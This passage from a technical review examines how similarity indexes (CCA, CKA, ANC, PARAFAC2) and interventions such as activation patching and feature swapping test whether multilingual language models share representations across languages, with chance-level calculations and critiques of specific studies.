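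This matters most for the decline across layers. If activations vary less in the upper layers of either model, the signatures will fall even if the correlation between the two models stays the same. One remedy would be to divide each C_l by the overall scale of Y_l and Z_l, much as CKA does.

Harshman warned that PARAFAC2 does not apply directly to correlation matrices, because dividing each variable by its own standard deviation changes the model. Standardising each neuron separately within each language would do the same. If a neuron's activations had a standard deviation of 2 in Hindi and 0.5 in French, standardising would halve them in Hindi and double them in French. A V that fitted both languages before might then no longer do so.

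The quality of the monolingual model affects the result too. If the Finnish monolingual model is poor, the Finnish signature may be low even when the multilingual model handles Finnish well. Equal amounts of text do not guarantee equally good models, because 30 million tokens may produce a better model for a language with few word forms than for one with many.

### Costs and assumptions

The main practical difficulty is training comparable monolingual models. Zhao and colleagues trained 34 for the basic analysis, each taking about two days on four graphics processors, and more for the romanisation and low-resource tests. A full set for a language model with billions of parameters would take far more computation, and many languages do not have enough text to train a matching model. The check on the public XLM-R suggests that small monolingual models may be adequate for the middle layers, at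 least for a model of similar size and design.

The method also assumes that the two models are linearly related, that one V suits every language and that U_lᵀU_l is constant across languages. Zhao and colleagues do not report how well the factorisation fits each language. If it fits a language badly, that language's signature could be misleading. Fitting the freer model that Harshman described would be one way to check for this.

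The evidence for using PARAFAC2 on multilingual activations comes mainly from this one study. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only the RoBERTa and XLM-R designs, uses small training sets and examines grammar but not meaning.

With parallel sentences, a researcher could use the arrangement of Chew and colleagues and would not need the monolingual models. Each matrix would have one row per neuron and one column per sentence, so V would describe patterns across sentences that all the languages share. A language's signature would measure how strongly its activations follow each pattern. Unlike the comparison with monolingual models, this would test directly whether translations share content, but it would bring back the problems of parallel text. It would still rate A and B as identical, because U_l would again absorb the swapped neurons.

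## Telling a real similarity from chance and from dominant directions

Unrelated data rarely scores zero on CCA or CKA, so a CCA score of 0.5 can be strong evidence that two languages share structure or no evidence at all, depending on the number of sentences and neurons used. A few dominant directions can also determine a score, regardless of the rest of the activations.

### Too few sentences

Kornblith and colleagues proved that some indexes stop working altogether when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are sentences. If an index is invariant to invertible linear transformation, it then gives the same score to every activation matrix whose rows are independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The proof constructs a transformation that turns any such matrix into any other:

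1. Take two n-by-p matrices X and Y with independent rows, where p is at least n.
2. Add p − n rows to X that are independent of one another and perpendicular to the rows already there. The result, X′, is a square matrix with independent rows, so it has an inverse. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
4. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y.
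5. The index ignores the transformation A, so X and Y must get the same score when compared with any third matrix.

The rows of a centred matrix add up to zero, so the other rows determine the last one. The argument therefore already holds when p is n − 1, for example with three sentences and two neurons.

| Sentence | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (2, −4) |

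The matrix with rows (0, 3) and (−2, 1) maps each activation in X to the corresponding one in Y, so both canonical correlations are 1. The values in Y are arbitrary, and almost any others would also give correlations of 1.

With 769 sentences or fewer, CCA therefore reveals nothing about the 768 neurons of mBERT. A causal model with 4,096 neurons needs more than 4,097 sentences, far more than the 1,012 FLORES sentences that several studies used. PWCCA has the same problem, because it takes a weighted average of correlations that all equal 1. SVCCA avoids the problem if it keeps few enough directions.

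### The chance level of CCA and ANC

With more sentences, the score starts to become informative, but unrelated data still scores above zero. We can calculate how far above zero when the score is the mean squared canonical correlation.

After centring, each column of an activation matrix is a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Whitening turns the p columns of each language into perpendicular vectors of length 1. Take one such column from X. Its n − 1 squared coordinates add up to 1, so if X is unrelated to Y, each of them averages 1/(n − 1). The columns of Y span p of the dimensions, so on average they capture p/(n − 1) of the column's squared length. This captured share, averaged over the columns of X, is the mean squared canonical correlation:

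chance level = p/(n − 1)

The similarity expected by chance is p/n, where p is the number of neurons and n is the number of sentences. For 768 neurons, this is 0.26 with 3,000 sentences, about as many as Kudugunta and colleagues had, and 0.05 with the 15,000 of Singh and colleagues. In SVCCA, p is the number of retained directions. If the two matrices differ in width, p is the larger width.

The plain mean of the correlations lies between their mean square and the square root of that mean square, so for 3,000 sentences the chance level is between 0.26 and 0.51. In Google's tutorial, which used 500 neurons and 10,000 images, random numbers scored 0.19, within the corresponding limits of 0.05 and 0.22.

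ANC has a much lower chance level because it fits no weights. The correlation between two unrelated neurons varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), and its average absolute value is about 0.8 times that. With the 10,000 sentences that Del and Fishel used, ANC between unrelated languages would be about 0.008, regardless of how many neurons the model has.

### Why CKA is biased upwards

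CKA compares two tables of dot products between sentences. The diagonal of each table holds every sentence's dot product with itself, which is always positive. In a wide layer, unrelated sentences have dot products close to zero, so the diagonal dominates both tables and makes them similar whatever the sentences mean.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for the CKA score of two random matrices. When both have p columns, the formula reduces to p/(p + n + 1). The table compares the three chance levels for 768 neurons. The CKA column applies when all neurons vary equally and independently.

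| Sentences | Mean squared CCA | CKA | ANC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,012 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.025 |
| 3,000 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.008 |
| 15,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

The bias also occurs when two languages do share something. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves this for a simple case where half the variance in each matrix comes from a common signal. The true CKA is 0.25, but for a fixed number of examples the measured value approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

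The correction is to set the diagonal of each table to zero, centre the remaining entries with a formula that allows for the missing ones, and then compute CKA as before. This debiased version averages about zero for unrelated data and can be slightly negative. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

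Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions than random numbers do, which reduces the bias. The average CKA over all shuffles of the rows is √(d_X d_Y)/(n − 1). For each language, d is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. If two directions hold nearly all the variance in each language, d is at most about 2, so the chance level with 1,012 sentences is at most about 0.002.

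The bias can therefore be much larger for one model than for another. At the layer Holmström and colleagues examined, it took two directions to explain 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B and 3,477 in OPT-6.7B, a mostly English model. Ordinary CKA probably overstates similarity more for OPT than for Qwen, which would help to explain why it varied so little across the 21 models. Holmström and colleagues instead attribute this to the direction that all of a model's activations share. That seems less likely, since centring removes a constant offset before CKA is computed.

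### Four checks

**Shuffling the translations** means keeping the English rows in place, putting the other language's rows in random order, and recomputing the index. Any similarity that remains cannot come from matching content, so the real score fails this check if the shuffled scores are close to it.

Murphy and colleagues found such a failure when they compared image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brain activity. With brain scans of 720 images, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for correctly matched images than for shuffled ones, and with magnetic recordings the two were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. With correctly matched images, it was positive for some brain regions in the scans, mostly early visual areas, but not for the magnetic recordings. By contrast, the CKA of 0.72 that Zhou and colleagues found between languages fell to 0.15 when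 they shuffled the translations.

Shuffling also breaks the match in sentence length, so shuffling only among sentences of similar length is safer. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles whenever the examples come in groups, such as several sentences from one article.

One way to check whether a similarity is due to chance is to find the CCA weights on half of the sentence pairs, apply them unchanged to the other half, and correlate the resulting weighted sums. With 3,000 unrelated pairs and 768 neurons, the mean squared correlation would be about 0.51 on the 1,500 pairs used for fitting. On the other 1,500, the correlations would scatter around zero, with a typical size of 0.03. A large drop between the halves means that CCA has fitted coincidences.

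Adding a constant to the variances before whitening usually improves the held-out score. But Kornblith and colleagues show that the resulting index, when suitably normalised, moves from CCA towards CKA as the constant grows, so it becomes harder to say what the index measures.

**Varying the number of sentences and directions** can help tell a real similarity from chance. Doubling the number of sentences roughly halves the chance level of the mean squared correlation, from 0.26 at 3,000 sentences to 0.13 at 6,000. A score that keeps halving with each doubling is mostly chance, whereas a real similarity levels off. For SVCCA, a score that rises in proportion to the number of retained directions is just as suspect. A score that falls as directions are added may still reflect a real similarity, because the languages may share only their strongest directions.

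Paraphrases in one language give a more realistic ceiling than a score of 1. A translation differs from its source in wording and length, so even a model that treated all languages identically would score below 1. Suppose shuffled pairs score 0.10, French translations 0.60 and English paraphrases 0.65. The translations then score 0.50 above chance and the paraphrases 0.55, so the change of language accounts for little of the gap between the translations' score and 1.

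If paraphrases score barely higher than shuffled pairs, the index or the pooling method is responding to wording, and a low score between languages means little. If translations score well above paraphrases, they probably match their originals in form as well as meaning, for example because the translator kept word order that a paraphrase would change.

### Calibrated scores

Gröger and colleagues turn the first check into a general correction. They shuffle the rows at least 200 times, pool the shuffled scores with the real one, and find the threshold τ that marks off the top 5%. The calibrated score is

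calibrated = (score − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if the real score is below the threshold. For instance, a score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.15/0.55 = 0.27. A perfect score stays at 1. In their simulations, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, and the same procedure works for indexes that have no known correction.

The procedure can also correct for choosing the best result. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all the layers, record the highest score, and repeat. They then set the threshold from these highest scores, because calibrating each comparison separately and then taking the maximum does not correct for the selection.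 A study that reports only the layer where two languages are most similar needs the same correction.

Gröger and colleagues used calibration to re-examine the Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that models' activations converge as the models improve, even between image models and text models. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The table gives the correlation between a language model's performance and its similarity to vision models.

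| Index | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (10 per example) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

In the row for debiased CKA, debiasing had already corrected for the width of the layers, so choosing the best layer probably produced much of the remaining 0.65. The count of shared neighbours hardly changed because its chance level is tiny. With 10 neighbours among 1,023 other examples, unrelated models would share about 1% of them, however wide their layers are.

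Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree on which examples are close together but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. The evidence for agreement on which examples are close is strong, but the claim about overall geometry is less certain, because a correlation of 0.45 remains for linear CKA and all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance.

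They also argue that the models disagree on the exact distances between neighbours, because a version of CKA that counts only very close examples showed no similarity beyond chance. But its raw scores were near 1 for every pair. At that setting, each example may count as close only to itself, which would leave CKA almost nothing to compare.

### Dominant directions and unusual sentences

A score can pass the shuffling check and still describe only a small part of the activations. CKA weights each direction by its variance, and an earlier example showed how one mismatched neuron could pull the score down to 0.07. The reverse can also happen. Suppose 767 neurons have a variance of 1 and are unrelated between two languages, while one neuron has a variance of 100 and matches perfectly. CKA is then

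100²/(100² + 767) = 0.93

although ANC is close to zero. Debiasing doesn't change this, because the match is real. Shuffling 1,012 sentences would lower the score to about 0.07, so the 0.93 would look like strong evidence of general similarity.

A small group of unusual sentences has the same effect. If 5% of the sentences are headings, and one neuron's value is 46 for headings and 0 for everything else, its variance is about 100. Murphy and colleagues cite work by Davari and colleagues, who used this weakness to show that they could change CKA almost at will by moving a subset of the examples, without changing what the network did.

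The simplest test is to remove the strongest one or two directions from each language and recompute CKA. In the example, the score would fall from 0.93 to about zero. A researcher can also leave out the sentences with the most extreme activations. Holmström and colleagues recommend publishing, with any similarity score, the number of directions that hold 98% of the variance and the average cosine similarity between random activations. Readers can use these figures to spot a possible problem, but not to tell whether it has raised or lowered the score.

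One large neuron cannot dominate ANC, but a few extreme sentences can still distort the correlation for each neuron.

### Tests with a known answer

A researcher can also test an index on a case where the right answer is known, as in the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues described earlier. The table adds results for more indexes and for CKA on transformers, all as percentages of correct matches. The ranges for transformers cover four recording points in each layer.

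| Index | Image networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4 | 85–95 |
| CCA, mean square | 10.6 | 88–95 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 76–90 |
| SVCCA, mean square | 15.1 | 85–91 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87–96 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 37–84 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 74–96 |

Chance levels may explain much of the difference. The layers of the image networks varied in width, and CCA's chance level rises with width, so a wide layer could outscore the correct one. A result of 1.4% is well below guessing, which suggests that CCA systematically favoured the wrong layers. In the transformers, all layers had the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens, enough to keep the chance level near 0.01 even for 1,024 neurons. The poor results on image networks are therefore a weak reason to reject CCA for language models when enough sentences are available.

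Layer matching covers only one kind of difference. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed a broader standard, that an index should respond to changes that affect what a network does and ignore other changes. ReSi, a benchmark from 2025, compares many indexes on models that researchers deliberately made different, for example by training some on random labels.

However, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, models that produce different outputs must differ internally, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference, but models with the same outputs may also work differently inside. A benchmark based on behaviour can therefore show that an index has missed a difference more easily than it can show that an index has reported one that isn't there.

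A model trained mostly on one language is the closest thing to a known answer for testing similarity indices on multilingual models. Holmström and colleagues included OPT for this reason. In the scores given earlier, ANC separated it clearly from Qwen3-8B, while CKA hardly did. But an index that detects only large contrasts can also pass this test. When Holmström and colleagues left out the OPT models, the rank correlation with transfer fell from 0.84 to 0.64 for ANC and from 0.90 to 0.78 for the neighbour-based index ILO.

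## Testing a similarity score with interventions

A similarity index compares activations without changing them, so it cannot show whether later layers use what two languages share. An intervention changes some of a model's activations or weights and measures the effect on its output. For example, Chang and colleagues projected and shifted activations in XLM-R, and Muller and colleagues re-initialised layers of mBERT. More recent experiments move content from one language to another inside the model, which comes closer to testing whether later layers use shared content in the same way for both languages.

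### A layer with ten directions

Suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and the next layer uses only the tenth. The model predicts a plural verb if that neuron's activation is positive and a singular verb if it is negative. A researcher takes an English sentence with a singular subject, replaces some of its activations with those from a French sentence with a plural subject, and checks whether the predicted verb changes.

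If directions one to nine match perfectly between the languages and the tenth is unrelated, nine canonical correlations are 1 and the last is 0, so mean CCA is 0.9. But replacing the nine matched values has no effect on the verb, because the next layer doesn't use them. If only the tenth direction matches, mean CCA is 0.1, yet replacing that single value makes the model predict a plural verb.

An intervention can fail because the two languages' activations differ by a rotation. Suppose English stores number in the tenth direction and another feature in the first, while French stores number in the first and the other feature, with its sign reversed, in the tenth. CCA is 1, and the model can still handle French if its later layers read number from the first direction for French sentences. But if the researcher copies the whole French activation into the English run, the tenth direction no longer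 contains number, and the verb does not follow the French subject. Undoing the rotation before copying would make the transfer work, so a failed copy does not rule out shared content.

| What matches | Mean CCA | CKA | ANC | Effect of copying the matched directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine directions the next layer ignores | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |
| Only the direction it uses | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The verb becomes plural |
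| All ten, after a rotation | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | The verb does not follow the French subject |

The French sentence has to differ from the English one in a way that changes the value in the tenth direction. If it were an exact translation with the same value, replacing one value with the other would leave the output unchanged whether or not the model used that direction.

### How the interventions work

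Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and store the activation at one layer and token.
2. Run it on a target prompt and, at the same layer, replace the activation of a chosen token with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with that of an unpatched run.
4. Repeat at other layers, and with unrelated source prompts as a control.

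A researcher can also change an activation x along one direction v of length 1. Removing the direction gives x − (v·x)v and tests whether the model's output depends on it. This is the one-dimensional case of removing a language subspace. Adding the direction with strength c gives x + cv and tests whether it is enough to change the output. For example, if x = (3, 4) and v = (0, 1), removal gives (3, 0), and addition with c = 2 gives (3, 6).

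*When Less Language is More* removed language-specific components while models were running. This improved reasoning in 10 models and 11 languages, but the top layers had to keep their language features for the answers to stay in the right language. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) did the opposite, comparing successful reasoning in a high-resource language with failures on the same problems in a low-resource one and adding the features that differed. This closed 25% to 33% of the gap for four languages in two models, which suggests that the models could already do some of the reasoning they were failing to apply.

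A sparse autoencoder supplies directions without needing labelled examples. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x = b + Σ fᵢvᵢ + ε

Here b is a constant, vᵢ is the direction for feature i, fᵢ is the strength of that feature, and ε is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. For any given activation, most strengths are zero. To switch a feature off, a researcher sets fᵢ to zero and leaves ε unchanged. Raising fᵢ from 2 to 5 adds 3vᵢ to the activation, so raising a feature's strength is the same as adding its direction.

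Transplanting a subnetwork intervenes on weights instead of activations. The researcher finds a subset of weights that is enough to perform a task in one language and tests whether it also works in another.

### Moving a word from one prompt to another

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) applied activation patching to Llama 2 7B. Each prompt contained five examples of single-word translation and then a new word to translate. In a typical pair, the source prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". For each of 200 pairs, the researchers copied the activation of the last token from the source run to the target run, one layer at a time.

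| Layer patched | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Patching in the middle range changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The last token therefore seems to receive the output language first and the concept a few layers later.

Dumas and colleagues then patched a different position, the last token of the word to be translated, and replaced its activation at a chosen layer and all later ones. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", so the patch had transferred the meaning but not the language. Unlike in the rotated example, the model could use an activation from a German word directly in place of one from a French word, without any fitted map between the languages.

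This result still allows two explanations. The model might represent a concept separately from its language, or it might store a specifically German "book" and be able to translate that into Chinese. To distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over five source prompts with different languages. If each activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average keeps the concept part intact. If the two are entangled, the average should be a blend that the model cannot translate. Averaging across languages raised the probability of the correct Chinese word, but averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not, so the gain did not come merely from averaging out noise.

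The test is weaker because the target language, Chinese, was also one of the five source languages, along with German, Dutch, Spanish and Russian. A fifth of the average therefore came from the word the model had to produce, which could account for some of the improvement.

The same gain appeared in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. Dumas and colleagues also inserted averaged activations into a prompt that asked for a definition. The resulting definitions were about as close to a reference dictionary's as those the model wrote when given the word itself, and sometimes slightly closer. These experiments used simple concepts, and the researchers note that they did not test words tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

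### Shared features for grammar

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied grammar in Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each model and a separate classifier for each combination of language and grammatical property, such as gender in French. To find the features that most influenced a classifier, they multiplied the change in each feature's strength by the slope of the classifier's output with respect to that feature. This estimates the effect of patching each feature without a separate run for each.

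Brinkmann and colleagues kept the top 32 features for each classifier. Up to half of them were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. They then switched off every feature that appeared in the top set of at least two languages, and the classifiers' average accuracy in Llama fell to 61%, near chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a small group of features accounted for most of the effect.

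That experiment shows what the classifiers use, and the researchers had trained the classifiers themselves. The evidence about the model comes from a second experiment on translation between English, French, German and Turkish. Brinkmann and colleagues chose one feature each for tense, gender and number, and set it to a multiple of its highest normal value while the model translated. They then gave the finished text to the unmodified model and applied the classifiers, so a label could change only if the text had changed.

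A single feature was often enough to change the grammar of the translation, for example from present to past tense, and it rarely affected other properties. For some properties, though, one feature was often not enough. Some features with a large effect on a classifier had little effect on what the model wrote. A concept can therefore be easy to read from the activations in many languages without controlling the output, as with the nine matched directions in the example.

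### Language features and concept neurons

In Llama 2, patching could change the output language separately from the meaning. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) looked for the features that control the output language. A cross-layer transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features reproduce what a model's layers compute instead of the activations, and one feature can contribute to several later layers. These differences let researchers trace how early features lead to later ones.

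Small 12-layer models were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. Each feature was scored on how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages, using entropy divided by its maximum. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores log 2/log 5 = 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. The average score rose from the early to the middle layers and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on no English, so the shared middle layers do not depend on English as a pivot. A four-layer model did not show the pattern.

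Harrasse and colleagues then switched off one language's features in the late layers and added another's, with strengths taken from translated prompts. Words in the new language moved up substantially in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, but getting the right word to the top typically required further changes or a search over different strengths. These late features clearly influence the output language but don't fully control it. The intervention also provides little evidence about the middle layers, where the main evidence for sharing is still which features are active together.

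In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) intervened on meaning instead of language and compared stages of training. They tested 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", on versions of BLOOM-560M saved during training. For each concept and language, they ranked neurons by how well their activations separated sentences containing the concept from other sentences. By the end of training, about a sixth of the top 500 neurons were the same in any two languages, compared with less than 1% expected by chance.

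The test fixes the top 500 neurons for a concept at their typical values and has the model generate text from a prompt with no words. After 10,000 training steps, fixing the neurons found with Spanish sentences about earthquakes made the model write about earthquakes in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, the same procedure usually produced English text. Fixing neurons found with Swahili sentences never produced Swahili.

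The change suggests that neurons which first encoded a concept together with its language later encoded the concept alone, so the model defaulted to the languages it had seen most. The evidence about language is firmer than the evidence about meaning. Riemenschneider and Frank counted the languages across 100 texts per concept, but they illustrate the topics with samples, some of which are only loosely related to the concept. For example, one text for "joy", from Chinese-derived neurons, only praises someone's photographs.

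### Swapping features during reasoning

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) make the most direct comparison of similarity scores with interventions. They gave five models 250 school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept those that a model solved in all six languages. They used CKA to choose a range of layers for each model, then trained two sparse autoencoders at every chosen layer. The baseline learned only to reproduce activations, while the contrastive version also learned to give similar features to activations from the same problem in different languages.

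For each pair of languages, they found the features active in both and replaced their strengths in one language with those from the other. They measured the disruption with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For example, a change from 90% and 10% to 50% and 50% gives 0.37. They then subtracted the disruption caused by swaps within one language and divided the result by the number of features swapped. A lower figure means the features are more interchangeable.

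Contrastive training raised the CKA between languages at nearly every layer, but often failed to make the features more interchangeable.

| Model | Active features shared, baseline | Average rise in CKA | Layers with less disruption per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
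| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

The late layers of the two Qwen models gave the best results. At layer 34 of Qwen3-4B, the contrastive version shared 69% of its active features between languages, and the disruption per feature fell from 0.0065 to 0.0011. The features were still only partly interchangeable, since the swap changed the model's most likely next token in 20% of cases, compared with 35% for the baseline.

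Gemma had the most features shared across languages but the worst intervention results. At layer 15 of the baseline version, languages had 96% of their active features in common, yet swapping feature strengths between languages changed the most likely next token 63% of the time. With contrastive training, the swap changed it 77% of the time. Two languages can therefore activate almost the same features at strengths that are not interchangeable in the model.

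The Llama results are harder to interpret because the disruption is divided by the number of features swapped. At layer 27, the baseline version swapped about 5 features with a disruption of 0.0126 each, and the contrastive version swapped about 22 with 0.0030 each, so the total disruption was about 0.066 in both cases. At layers 23 to 25 the total rose, but Bogdanov and Huang count these layers as improvements too. Their count is defensible, since at layer 27 the contrastive version swapped about four times as many features with the same total disruption. The Qwen result is more convincing because the total disruption also fell, at 19 of the 25 layers.

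A small disruption could also mean that the model ignores the features, as with the nine matched directions. Bogdanov and Huang checked this at seven layers by taking feature strengths from a different problem. This was more disruptive than taking them from the same problem in 12 of 14 comparisons, so the strengths carry some problem-specific information. Gemma's baseline was one of the two exceptions, so its shared features seem largely unrelated to the problem being solved.

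Part of the Gemma result may have arisen because the researchers trained the autoencoders on standardised activations but used unstandardised ones for the main swaps. Without standardisation, a few neurons with very large activations could switch on the same features for almost any text, and Nguyen and colleagues found one such neuron in this model. A check with standardised activations gave the same conclusion for Qwen, but results at layers with little sharing depended more on whether the activations were standardised.

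The study also provides less evidence about reasoning than its title implies. Bogdanov and Huang measured the output at the end of the reasoning, just before the model writes its answer in a fixed format. The most consistently shared features marked sentence endings and phrases that introduce an answer. The test set for Llama contained only nine problems.

### Transplanting subnetworks

In *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models* (2022), Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues compared the weights that mBERT needs for different languages. They trained it on a task in one language, deleted the 10% of weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their original values and repeated this until they had deleted half. They did this for predicting hidden words, recognising names and judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), in up to 11 languages.

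Foroutan and colleagues measured the overlap between two subnetworks as the number of weights they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two random subnetworks that each contain half the weights would share about a quarter of all weights and together cover three-quarters, so the overlap expected by chance is about 33%. They then took the subnetwork found for one language, retrained it on another, and compared its score with that of the second language's own subnetwork. They counted the transfer as a success if the two scores differed by no more than one standard deviation.

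On XNLI, the English and French subnetworks worked for every other language tested. None of the transfers succeeded for predicting hidden words or recognising names, although name recognition had the highest overlap of the three tasks. Overlap therefore did not predict which transfers would work.

The failure on names was mild, with most languages keeping about 98% of their performance. In German, the English subnetwork scored 87.5 and the German one 89.0. The high overlap may also have little to do with language. If training on names barely changes the weights, those that started close to zero are still the smallest at the end, and the procedure deletes the same ones each time. Subnetworks from two runs on the same language overlapped by 98.7% for names and 92.2% for the other tasks, which fits this explanation.

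The researchers retrained each subnetwork, so they tested whether it was a good starting point for a second language, not whether the two languages have interchangeable activations. Experiments with re-initialised layers have the same limitation.

Researchers can also transplant whole layers between models. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* describes work by Bandarkar and colleagues, who trained one model as a language expert and another as a reasoning expert. They combined the first and last few layers of the language expert with the middle layers of the reasoning expert, which improved multilingual reasoning. This kind of swap requires the two models to have compatible coordinates, so models that started from different random weights would probably face the rotation problem.

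### When an intervention raises similarity

Researchers can also intervene first and measure similarity afterwards. In *Steering into New Embedding Spaces*, Sundar, Williamson and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons whose activations best identify a language, such as Spanish, and fixed each one at its average activation for that language. They used 2,000 neurons in Aya-8b and PolyLM-13b and 100 in Bloom-7b. The intervention usually made the models write in the chosen language. Sundar and colleagues then mean-pooled the last layer's activations for 1,012 parallel sentences in 22 languages.

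| Model | Cosine distance between languages, before | After | Median gain in finding translations, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-8b | 0.72 | 0.19 | 32% |
| Bloom-7b | 0.72 | 0.17 | 14% |
| PolyLM-13b | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.5% |

The fall in distance is less impressive than it looks, because fixing neurons at constant values tends to push every sentence's vector in the same direction, which alone makes the vectors more similar. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a distance of 0.04, although the difference between the two vectors is unchanged. Centring the vectors would remove this effect.

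The improvement in retrieving translations is better evidence, because the correct translation has to come closer than the other candidates. Fixing the neurons that differ most between languages removes much of what sets a sentence apart from its translation, as removing a language subspace does. In Aya, the fall in a language's distance to Spanish had a correlation of 0.86 with its gain in retrieval accuracy. For English the correlation was only 0.10, so a fall in distance does not reliably lead to better retrieval.

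As Sundar and colleagues held more neurons at fixed values, the models' activations became more similar across languages, but their perplexity rose, meaning they became worse at predicting text. Greater similarity therefore does not necessarily mean better multilingual processing.

### What can go wrong with an intervention

An intervention can produce activations that never occur in normal use. Brinkmann and colleagues often had to set features far above their usual range, and some of the resulting text was nonsensical, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Patching part of an activation can cause the same problem even when every value is within its normal range, because the combination of values may not occur in normal use. If the output changes, the cause may be this disruption rather than the content of the patch. A change of the same size to random directions or neurons is a good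 control, since it causes similar disruption without carrying the content.

A lack of effect is also ambiguous, because the model may encode the same information in more than one direction. Suppose two directions both encode number and the next layer uses whichever value is larger in magnitude. Removing either direction alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. Removing both would reveal the effect. Such redundancy is plausible at least for language identity, since Punglia and colleagues could still recover it almost perfectly after removing the directions that seemed to encode it.

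Results also depend on the task and the features chosen. Dumas and colleagues found that the output language reached the last token before the concept did, but they cite Fierro and colleagues, who found the opposite order when models recalled facts. Brinkmann and colleagues picked the features for their translation test partly because their activations were easy to interpret, so a success with those features shows only that some shared features control grammar. In the ten-direction example, a model might use one of the other nine directions for a task that depended on tense instead of number, which would reverse the conclusion.

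Computing time limits how widely researchers can use interventions to check similarity scores. A similarity score needs one pass over the sentences in each language, while exact activation patching needs a new run for every layer, position or feature. Bogdanov and Huang's tests on five models, none larger than 4 billion parameters, took about 60 hours on one graphics processor. Harrasse and colleagues needed thousands of processor hours to train their models and transcoders.

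### Using similarity to decide where to intervene

Similarity scores are easier to compute than interventions are to run, so researchers often use the scores to choose where to intervene. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* does this in LLaMA3-8B. Tezuka and Inoue first located the middle layers where translations have the most similar activations. They then searched the first twenty layers for neurons that move a sentence's activation towards the shared region, which they defined as the average position of English sentences and their translations.

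Switching off the top 1,000 of these neurons, or 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced the difference in similarity between translations and unrelated sentences. It also made the model worse at answering questions it had previously answered fairly well. The table shows its average F1 score and the change after each intervention.

| Language | Original score | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
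|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
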